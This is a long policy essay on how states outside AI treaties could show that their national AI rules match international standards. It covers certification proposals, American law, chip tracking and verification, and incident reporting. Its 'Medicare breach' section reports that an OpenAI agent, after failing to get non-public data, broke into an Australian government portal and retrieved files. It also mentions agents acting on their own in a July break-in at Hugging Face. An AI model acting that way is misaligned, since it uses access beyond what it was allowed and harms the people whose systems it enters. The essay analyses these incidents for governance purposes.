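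The United States is the most important user of this route. It signed the Convention in 1990 and the Senate consented in 1992, but Congress has never passed the law the government would need to comply, so the country isn't an example of strong national rules replacing a treaty. American companies trade waste with Canada and Mexico under bilateral agreements from the 1980s, and with other OECD countries under OECD rules for waste sent for recycling.

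A non-member's access can shrink when the members extend their treaty. From January 2021 the Basel Convention covered most mixed and contaminated plastic waste, but OECD countries could not agree to add all of it to their system. The United States and Canada had made a separate arrangement two months earlier to keep their trade going. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, argued that this arrangement did not meet the requirements of Article 11. Most developing countries had no such agreement with the United States and could no longer lawfully accept this waste from it.

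Non-members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have an easier task, because any government can adopt its export guidelines without permission. Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan have formally declared that they follow them. Such adherents also accept later changes to the guidelines, although they have no part in making them. In return they get briefings and technical contacts but, like full members, no right to buy missile technology. The clearest legal benefit comes from US law. If an adherent has an understanding with the United States, exports that its government has lawfully authorised are normally exempt from US missile sanctions.

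China's experience shows that a declaration carries little weight without a trusted record. Washington sanctioned Chinese companies in the early 1990s over missile transfers to Pakistan. The Chinese government promised several times to respect the MTCR guidelines, published its own list of controlled missile items in 2002, and applied for membership in 2004. The members, who decide by consensus, did not admit it, and American officials remained worried about exports by Chinese companies. India also aligned its controls with the guidelines before it joined in 2016. A country that announces that its AI laws match an international declaration is in much the same position as an MTCR adherent. It needs no one's approval to make the announcement, but other governments decide how much to believe it.

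### Does the tax arrangement recognise equivalence or power?

The global minimum tax tops up taxes on multinationals' profits to 15 per cent. Suppose a multinational earns a profit of $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Ignoring deductions for staff and equipment, it owes a further $10 million. The country where it earned the profit can collect that money first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can take a share. Under the side-by-side arrangement, which applies to financial years starting in or after January 2026, only the country where the profit arose can collect the top-up from a group with an American parent.

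A country qualifies if its own tax system meets published criteria. The criteria include a headline corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on domestic profits, a broad tax on foreign profits, and no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15 per cent overall. In January 2026 the United States was the only country listed as qualifying. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, objected that the arrangement would let the largest American companies keep profits in tax havens.

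The history suggests that bargaining power decided the matter. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States and ordered officials to prepare countermeasures. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. The other G7 governments accepted the side-by-side idea in June, and Congress dropped the proposed increase. Whereas the Montreal Protocol's standard existed before anyone applied, the tax negotiators wrote their criteria after agreeing to accommodate one country. That country's headline federal rate of 21 per cent is just above the minimum they set.

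The American rules also produce different results. Since 2026 American parent companies have been able to deduct 40 per cent of most of their foreign subsidiaries' income before the 21 per cent tax applies, so the basic rate is

21 per cent x 0.6 = 12.6 per cent.

American groups owe 12.6 per cent tax on their foreign profits and can credit 90 per cent of the foreign tax they have paid, so they generally owe nothing more once their average foreign tax rate across all countries reaches 14 per cent (12.6 / 0.9). A group that earns half its foreign profits in a haven at 0 per cent and half elsewhere at 28 per cent reaches that average and may owe no further American tax on them. Under the global rules, other countries could have taxed the haven profits up to 15 per cent. A separate American minimum tax of 15 per cent has a similar averaging effect. It applies only to companies with average profits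 above $1 billion a year, while the global rules start at €750 million in revenue.

The American government does have an argument for equivalence. It has taxed foreign profits at a minimum rate since 2018, before the global deal existed. That tax no longer exempts a normal return on factories and equipment, whereas the global rules still exempt some profit to reflect local staff and assets. Havens can also collect the full 15 per cent themselves, and several, including Ireland and Singapore, have passed laws to do so. Other countries may therefore lose less than critics fear. The two systems are fairly close if the aim is a reasonable level of tax on each group worldwide. But the global tax was meant to end the advantage of shifting profits into a particular haven, and the two are not equivalent by that measure.

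The critics are therefore right about how the United States won the exemption and largely right about the difference in results. A smaller country with the same tax system could now apply under the published criteria, but it would have had little chance of getting them written to fit its laws. The Inclusive Framework is due to review the arrangement's effects by 2029. The United States is a member and can block consensus, so other countries would find it hard to withdraw the relief together without American agreement.

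## Certifying national AI rules

Negotiators settled the American tax exemption once, for one country, but a permanent body could make such judgements about AI routinely. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would carry out jurisdictional certification, which means approving a state's whole system of AI regulation instead of individual firms or models. Participating states would trade freely in AI only with certified countries. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems because the researchers expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI and agreement on military uses to take longer.

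### How the organisation would work

The organisation would write minimum standards together with national regulators, after consulting companies and academics. Each government could choose its own legal means of meeting them. As an example, Trager and colleagues sketch a standard that requires a country to issue three kinds of licence:

- Developers need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations. They tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and either the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks.
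- Companies that train such models need a licence of their own, which depends on their security and their record of compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips need one too. They must account for their chip purchases, turn away unlicensed AI companies and report customers who train frontier models.

The MIRI draft treaty bans training above 10^24 operations, while this standard would only require a licence above that level. The threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times higher, and the state issues no licences, so the law would fail a test that compared its text with the standard's.

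The organisation's assessors would check whether a state had written the standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. They would probably also check whether the state's system achieved a defined set of outcomes. The state's own regulator would still deal with the companies. A country without the staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explained why outside checks matter by saying that people would have less faith in a lift if the sign inside showed that the building's owner had inspected it.

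The organisation could not punish anyone, but its certificates would matter because participating states would write them into their trade laws. A state would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate, and would refuse to export AI chips and models to countries without one. In the broadest version, the import rule would cover any product developed with the help of AI. A carmaker that had used an uncertified country's model to design its brakes could lose an export market, even if the car contained no AI. Customs officers would struggle to detect such use, and Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

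A stricter version would certify only countries that apply these trade restrictions. Sanctions usually depend on political will, but here a government that wanted to spare a trading partner would have to change the international rules or risk losing its own certificate. The Montreal Protocol similarly required non-parties that were exempt from its trade ban to apply the ban to others. But a few large markets could bring the system down by leaving, because the remaining members would be reluctant to cut them off.

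### Lessons from aircraft, ships and banks

Three existing bodies supplied the model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines, but national governments decide whose aircraft may land. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, checks for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards and can bar a country's airlines if its authority doesn't. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the ICAO minimum.

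The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, also judges whether a country's laws work in practice, by assessing them against 11 intended outcomes. It puts countries with weak systems on a public "grey" or "black" list.

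Trager and colleagues cite the record of these bodies as evidence that certification could work for AI. Civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. The share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. That figure mostly reflects laws and regulations, and the same FATF review found that many countries still struggled to make them effective. The FATF's record is therefore good evidence that listing countries gets laws passed but weaker evidence of enforcement.

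### Certification without membership

A state that rejects AI treaties could probably still be certified. Trager and colleagues base certification on a state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and do not list joining a treaty as a condition. They note that the arrangement would not need powers granted by treaty, since states would comply to protect their trade. The certifying organisation could even be a private non-profit, like the one that manages the internet's domain names. But they also write of states joining the regime, and do not say whether a state outside it could apply.

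Existing practice suggests that a country can be assessed against an international body's standards without being a member. Taiwan does not belong to ICAO, yet the FAA, a national regulator, rates its aviation authority as meeting ICAO standards, and Taiwanese airlines fly to the United States. The FATF itself judges countries whether or not they have joined, and its black list includes Iran and North Korea, which are not members.

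A certified country outside the treaty would have no legal duty to other states to keep its rules. It could repeal them at any time, though it would then lose its certificate. In other respects it would be treated much like a member. It would open its regulators to foreign assessors, follow standards that others had a large part in writing and, under the stricter version, restrict trade with uncertified countries. A government that dislikes binding law might accept this, but the arrangement would have little appeal for one that objects to any international control of its AI industry.

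### Measurement, politics and secrets

Enforcement is hard to measure. An aviation authority's failures eventually show up as accidents, but the worst AI accidents should be rare, so a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for years. Trager and colleagues concede that the FATF has this problem too, because trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. Their proposal includes the test of outcomes and, as an option, an international register of who owns specialised AI chips and where they are. A register could reveal a large data centre that a national regulator had missed, but it would not show whether the regulator had been right to approve a particular model.

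Governments could also use assessments against their rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest a board with members from leading AI states, other states, technical experts and civil society, supported by a permanent staff independent of the members. They prefer enforcement through national trade law to the nuclear agency's system of referring violations to the UN Security Council, which they consider slow and highly politicised. These measures would do more to protect the integrity of certification than to secure the access to chips it is supposed to bring. A country would need certification to receive chips, but an exporting government could still refuse a certified country for its own reasons. Swiss stock exchanges lost access to EU investors in much the same way.

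The most serious difficulty is that the leading AI states may refuse to take part. They may fear that assessors will learn their companies' secrets, so the proposal includes several measures to reassure them. The organisation would deal with companies through their national regulators. Its staff would sign confidentiality agreements, and a government could brief the director and a few chosen staff in private, or recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it. States with the most advanced industries might have reserved seats on the board.

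Trager and colleagues accept that this would not fully solve the problem. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the organisation would need to know so it could lower its threshold, but telling the organisation could alert the company's competitors. They also acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons.

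Trager and colleagues' fallback is to begin with a smaller group of willing countries. That worked for the FATF, but its founders, the G7, included the largest financial centres. A group without the United States would have to either ban products made with American models or exempt the country it most wanted to influence. In 2023 Trager and colleagues expected leading states to adopt licensing, or something close to it, within a few years. The United States has not done so, and the proposed organisation would therefore have no national licensing system to certify there.

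### Recognition in existing AI laws

California already has a small recognition procedure in SB 53, though only for federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

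Once a developer tells the office that it wants to use the federal route, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that falls short of that standard breaks California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. Because the office can designate guidance, a federal document with no legal force of its own could become enforceable in California against companies that chose it. American derivatives regulators keep similar control over foreign dealers. The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework under state law. It also does not let the office recognise foreign or international rules.

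The EU's AI Act has no procedure for approving another country's rules on general-purpose models, unlike EU data protection law, which allows adequacy decisions for personal data. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU before putting such a model on the EU market, and the Act then applies to them in full. The Act lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU check high-risk AI systems, but not general-purpose models.

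An individual company has slightly more flexibility. A provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither the code of practice nor a harmonised standard can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". An American developer could offer the framework it wrote for SB 53 as evidence. The Commission would judge the framework by the Act's requirements, and its approval would cover only that company's measures, not California's law. A state outside a future treaty therefore could not rely on the Act to get its rules accepted in Europe. The EU would have to amend the Act or sign a separate agreement.

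### Grades for 24 countries

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh have produced the closest thing so far to a country-by-country assessment of frontier AI rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the 2023 certification proposal. The team used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, including the United States and China. The answers determine each country's grade on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) to D.

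The grades depend on particular combinations of answers rather than the number of positive ones. A country gets an A for incident reporting if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and published records of handling a real incident. Six countries earned an A or better for incident reporting, five for controls on deployment, such as powers to suspend a system, and 16 for setting standards. Passing a law does not count as carrying it out, so the method combines a comparison of texts with a limited test of enforcement.

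Some grading rules would matter a great deal if governments used the grades in trade decisions. State and provincial laws can count towards a country's grade. California's SB 53 alone gives the United States at least a B for incident reporting, although Congress has not required such reporting. General cybersecurity laws do not count unless they mention AI, which penalises countries that rely on them. A "no" means only that the team found no evidence in its sources, so a secretive government can look unprepared and an open one can look better than it is.

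The report leaves out military AI, and its sample omits the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to the supply of advanced chips. It does not measure whether a country's arrangements make its models safer. It also gives no overall scores, rankings or pass marks. That caution is sensible in a report from a Beijing-based body whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, since governments elsewhere might well have dismissed a ranking as political. But a certifier has to decide which countries pass.

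### American measures judged against the September Call

Governments test equivalence by text, result and enforcement, and these three tests can be applied to the United States at the end of 2026. The United States did not sign the September Call, but its government says it can manage the risks at home. The version of the Call published by the President of Finland contains one request for companies, one for governments and regional bodies, and one for UN members. The first two requests have several parts each, which the table lists separately.

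The main American measures in place are SB 53, the White House Accord, the federal government's voluntary model reviews, and the testing and standards work of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). New York's law is not yet in force, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. There is no agreed procedure for assessing whether national rules meet international commitments, so the verdicts are judgements that others could dispute.

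| What the Call requests | By text | By result | By enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish safety protocols | Met for large developers | Largely met | Partly met; small penalties |
| Mandatory testing before release | Not met | Partly met, where developers test anyway | Not met |
| Independent evaluation with enough access | Not met | Partly met; depends on the developer | Not met |
| Governments coordinate standards | Partly met | Partly met | No duty to enforce |
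| Governments share reports of serious incidents | Not met in law | Partly met | Not met |
| All regions have access to expertise and evaluation | Not met | Little evidence | No duty to enforce |
| UN members explore an international institution | Not met | Not met | Not met |

**Companies.** As written, American law meets only the request for transparent protocols, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 doesn't require a particular test before release or an outside evaluator, and the Accord's promise of external audits is voluntary.

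The verdict is more favourable if an assessor judges results. The Call's signatories presumably want someone qualified and independent to examine a dangerous model before the public can use it. A developer can achieve this without a legal duty by submitting its model to the federal reviews and giving outside evaluators proper access. SB 53 helps an assessor check this, since it requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. But this result depends on each developer's continued cooperation. The July break-in at Hugging Face also raises a problem for the Call itself, because it happened during testing, and a country could have required every test the leaders ask for and still had that accident.

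Limited enforcement lowers the assessment further. A developer that skips a voluntary review faces no penalty. If it breaks its own published framework, California can seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. The law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show how firmly the state will apply it.

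American officials have other laws available, including the federal computer-crime statute, under which hackers can go to prison. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, who wants governments to use such laws against AI developers, told cash.ch that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. But the statute would be difficult to apply to July's break-in because it generally punishes intentional access. The agents acted on their own, so prosecutors would have to prove what people at the company intended.

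Congress could change most of these verdicts. The FRONTIER Act would provide for licensed verifiers and emergency powers. If Congress passed it and officials enforced it, the United States could meet the request for independent evaluation more fully than most of the Call's signatories do.

The United States already does some of what the leaders ask on common standards. CAISI takes part in an international network of testing bodies that has run joint tests and, in February 2026, published areas of agreement on automated evaluations. The network's work is voluntary, as is the coordination requested in the Call. Neither SB 53 nor the Accord addresses the Call's other aim of giving every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

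Incident reporting shows how much certification depends on the test used. Judged by its text, American law requires incidents to be reported but does not require the reports to be shared. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

Some information gets out anyway. The leaders who signed the Call knew enough to cite cases of AI systems breaking into real networks, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though it doesn't help Kenya or Singapore. The duty in SB 53 is also narrower than it seems. It covers loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like July's,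 with no reported injuries, might not qualify.

An assessor would find little proof of enforcement. California's first anonymised summary of incident reports is not due until 2027. Although the state can punish a company for hiding an incident, there is no way to penalise the federal government if it fails to tell other countries about one.

Every test gives the same result for the international institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Hindustan Times, but the American government has rejected centralised international control of AI.

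A national agency could do part of the work. Other countries might adopt CAISI's standards voluntarily, as airlines pay attention to the FAA's, and an American president could invite foreign leaders to a meeting when a model became too capable. But other governments would depend on the president's willingness to call that meeting. They would also have to accept American verification of American companies, even though the United States has a stake in the result.

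No national rule can meet this request, however strict or well enforced, because the request requires states to act together. At this stage, the leaders only want UN members to explore an institution, and a government could join those talks without signing a treaty or changing any law. The United States fails to meet the request because of its foreign policy, and better AI legislation would not change that.

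## Showing compliance without treaty inspections

The verdicts on American measures rest mostly on published documents, because a foreign government has little other evidence. Even if California enforced SB 53 strictly and its staff questioned developers about every safety report, officials in Canberra or Nairobi would see only what California chose to publish. Members of a treaty with inspections can send their own inspectors, but a country outside the treaty has to find other ways to show that its rule exists, that companies obey it, and that the government's own secret projects do too.

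A government can prove that a rule exists by publishing it, although the US government did not publish the rulebook it discussed with frontier developers in August. Showing that companies comply is harder. It is hardest for secret projects, because the state wants to hide the evidence that would reassure other governments.

### Audits, joint tests and outside evaluators

A published audit is the easiest evidence about companies to obtain, but outsiders rarely see all of it. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years. These grounds are reasonable, but a foreign reader can't tell whether a blacked-out passage contains a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Governments also withhold information. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government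 website in June 2026, ministers published the 18 recommendations of an official review but not the review itself. The prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Joint testing gives another government its own test results. In late 2024, the American and British AI institutes together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This gave British officials first-hand knowledge of two American models without a treaty. The two institutes and Singapore's also ran a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Institutes need to agree on methods before they can rely on each other's scores, and their international network has only begun to agree on them.

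A joint test covers only the model the company hands over. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Testers could use it to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company later deploys, without the company revealing its weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined attack by a state.

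Evaluators working inside a company can see more, including internal records and systems the company never releases. But the company usually sets the terms. When METR, an American non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers access by law, but they would refer dangers to the US Secretary of Commerce, not to foreign governments. Congress could add a right for verifiers to share their findings with foreign AI institutes without the US joining any treaty.

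Employees can also provide evidence of compliance. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, but it does not cover reports to a foreign government.

### Checks on chips and data centres

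Evaluators can't test a model they don't know about, and outsiders would have to look at the hardware to find one. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking AI chips from the factory over searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. A less intrusive method would estimate each chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with servers around the world. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

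Tracking where chips are doesn't show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, in which the operator logs every job its chips perform and a verifier re-runs a sample in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the chip time left unaccounted for is too short for a large training run.

The books would have to be nearly complete. By the estimate behind the MIRI draft treaty, 16 Nvidia H100 chips need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so one chip performs about 3.1 x 10^22 a year. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could perform

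100,000 x 3.1 x 10^22 = 3.1 x 10^27 operations a year.

A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would use only about 3 per cent of the year's capacity. The operator would have to account for about 97 per cent of it before an outsider could rule out an undeclared run of that size.

Much of the technology for such checks isn't ready. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. The methods available now depend on cooperation. Software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 per cent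 accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power meters alone can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

Ansari also found that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical means of checking the computation figures that developers report. Their regulators therefore can't give foreign governments verified figures.

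Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need international verification if export controls and strong security preserved its lead in AI. It could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a time, without fear that others would build the same models. That would settle Washington's worry about foreign developers but give other governments no new evidence about American ones. Governments can often make up for missing verification technology with physical access. A state that admits inspectors, whether or not it has joined a treaty, can therefore offer better evidence today than one that waits for better chips.

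### India's nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspections provide a precedent for admitting inspectors without joining the main treaty. The IAEA uses accounting records, seals, cameras and visits, together known as safeguards, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty but still accept safeguards, though only on particular facilities and items.

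India negotiated its current agreement as part of a deal to reopen civil nuclear trade with the United States. In 2006 it published a plan to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and offered to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspection by 2014. The IAEA's board approved the agreement in August 2008. A month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export controls, exempted India from its rule against supplying states without full safeguards.

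India decides which facilities go on the list. It can't simply remove one later, although the preamble mentions unspecified "corrective measures" India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop. The plan left eight power reactors uninspected, along with India's fast breeder reactors, its enrichment plants and a research reactor that analysts believe makes plutonium for weapons. India accepted an additional protocol in 2014, but it's much narrower than the standard one and gives inspectors no right to look for undeclared activities. The IAEA can therefore confirm that the listed items stayed in peaceful use, but it can't draw that conclusion about India as a whole. Critics of the deal argued that imported uranium for the listed reactors would free India's own limited supply for bombs.

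A state outside an AI treaty could make a similar offer by naming its largest commercial data centres and inviting a foreign AI institute to inspect them. This would be much stronger evidence than a published audit. However, inspectors who measure uranium can find that some is missing if a government has diverted it, whereas a government could copy a model from an inspected data centre to a military network and leave the original in place. The critics' point about uranium also applies to chips, since a country that bought chips for its listed sites could use its other chips elsewhere.

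Inspecting named facilities is more useful in a state that licenses frontier training than in one that claims to have stopped it. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres if governments allow them. If an agreement banned these runs, violators would probably spread the work across smaller, hidden sites.

Neither arrangement would reveal much about secret government projects, but treaty membership might not either. The five recognised nuclear powers in the NPT, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they have volunteered. Even the MIRI draft would limit physical access at sites that matter for national security. A non-party that opened its commercial data centres to outsiders might therefore show them almost as much as a great power would under a treaty.

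### The US-China incident channel

Governments can also build trust by reporting their failures promptly. China and the United States announced on 26 September 2026 that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They want it to keep an accident or misunderstanding from becoming a security crisis.

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. The American broadcaster VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said they would use their talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

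The leaders met there on 19 November. In its summary, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. By early December, neither government appears to have said that the channel was open. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

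Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This promise concerns the states' own military systems, about which outsiders have the least evidence, and Bessent described no way to check it.

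### The Medicare breach

Even with a working channel, governments can share only what they know, and in the Australian case neither government seems to have learned of the breach for months. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

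In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the case. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed the sequence of events from those documents.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
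| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

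A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days, because the clock starts only when the company knows about the breach. OpenAI found the breach while searching back through billions of test and training runs, a review it began after the July break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to monitor agents during testing, it might have caught the breach in June, and the United States is best placed to impose that requirement. Australia could also monitor its own websites better. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

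A reporting duty would have helped shorten the 29-day delay that followed. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to inform those affected even with partial information. An Australian law with a 72-hour deadline, like the one New York will apply from January, would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days earlier. California's 15-day rule was already in force, but it might not cover a breach without injuries, and any report would have gone to California, not Australia.

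The Australian government now plans such a law. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a bill next year that would make incident reporting mandatory and create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The official review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

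A duty on governments to warn each other would have done less for Australia by itself. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states agreed a convention that requires them to notify countries that a nuclear accident could affect. A similar AI treaty could oblige the US government to warn Australia, whether or not the United States was legally responsible for the breach. But the US government could pass on a warning only after OpenAI had told it, so the treaty would work only alongside a US reporting law.

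A warning from the US government would matter more to countries with less influence over developers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A company that wants to keep selling in Australia has good reason to obey Australian law, but it might ignore a similar law in a small market. The government there would then depend on the US to warn it.

An international agreement could also have shortened the last nine days by requiring each government to name an office that takes urgent AI warnings at any hour. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. and went unread for almost 36 hours. Australia could set up such an office on its own, but a developer whose agents had broken into systems in several countries would need to know whom to call in each one.

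## What international law requires of a non-party

A treaty that obliged governments to warn each other about AI incidents would bind only the governments that joined it. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law.

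A non-party can consent to part of a treaty. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it takes on an obligation if the parties intended this and it accepts in writing, much as the MIRI draft treaty proposes for Taiwan. Under Article 36, it can gain a right as long as it keeps to the conditions attached. Article 37 limits how far the parties can change these obligations and rights without its agreement. A non-party that wants secure access to AI chips would therefore need the treaty to give it a right to that access. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant non-parties only permitted parties to trade with them, so it probably gave them no right that Article 37 would protect.

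The consent rule also protects non-parties from the sabotage and military strikes that the MIRI draft would allow. The parties can't agree among themselves to remove a non-party's protection under the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and few lawyers would say a training run is one.

The Security Council can impose duties on states that refuse a treaty, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups, whether or not the state had joined the treaties on those weapons. The United States and China could each veto a similar resolution on AI.

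### Signing without ratifying

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has one interim duty under Article 18 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*: it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has been in this position with the Council of Europe's AI convention since September 2024.

Governments usually end the duty by sending a letter saying they will not join the treaty. In 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute the Clinton administration had signed. The first Trump administration did the same with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. Trump's attacks on "globalist regulation" do not mention the Council of Europe's convention and are probably too general to count as clear notice that the United States will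 not join it.

The duty is narrow in any case. It forbids acts that would make later compliance pointless, such as destroying a painting after signing a treaty to return it, but it doesn't require a signatory to start complying. The convention's purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves governments wide discretion over private companies. Congress could still pass a law on frontier developers after ratification, so not passing one before then would hardly breach Article 18.

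The interim duty would matter more for a treaty with strict limits. If a government signed the MIRI draft and then rushed through a training run far above the draft's limit before the treaty took effect, the model that the treaty was meant to prevent would already exist.

### Promises that bind the state making them

France stayed out of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, over its tests in the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. In December the Court held that these statements bound France, so the Court no longer needed to decide the dispute. It looked for an intention to be bound, and did not require a written document, another state's acceptance or anything in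 return.

France had thus accepted a central duty of a treaty it refused to join. This is probably the best legal precedent for a state that wants to make a firm commitment on AI without joining the treaty. But the promise covered only what France had said. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, the Court refused to reopen the case because its earlier judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

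The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew ten guiding principles from this and similar cases in 2006. A binding declaration must be public and show that the state intends to be bound. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make one by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority in the area concerned. The declaration can be oral, but it must be clear and specific, and if its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. The state can't revoke it arbitrarily, especially if others have relied on it.

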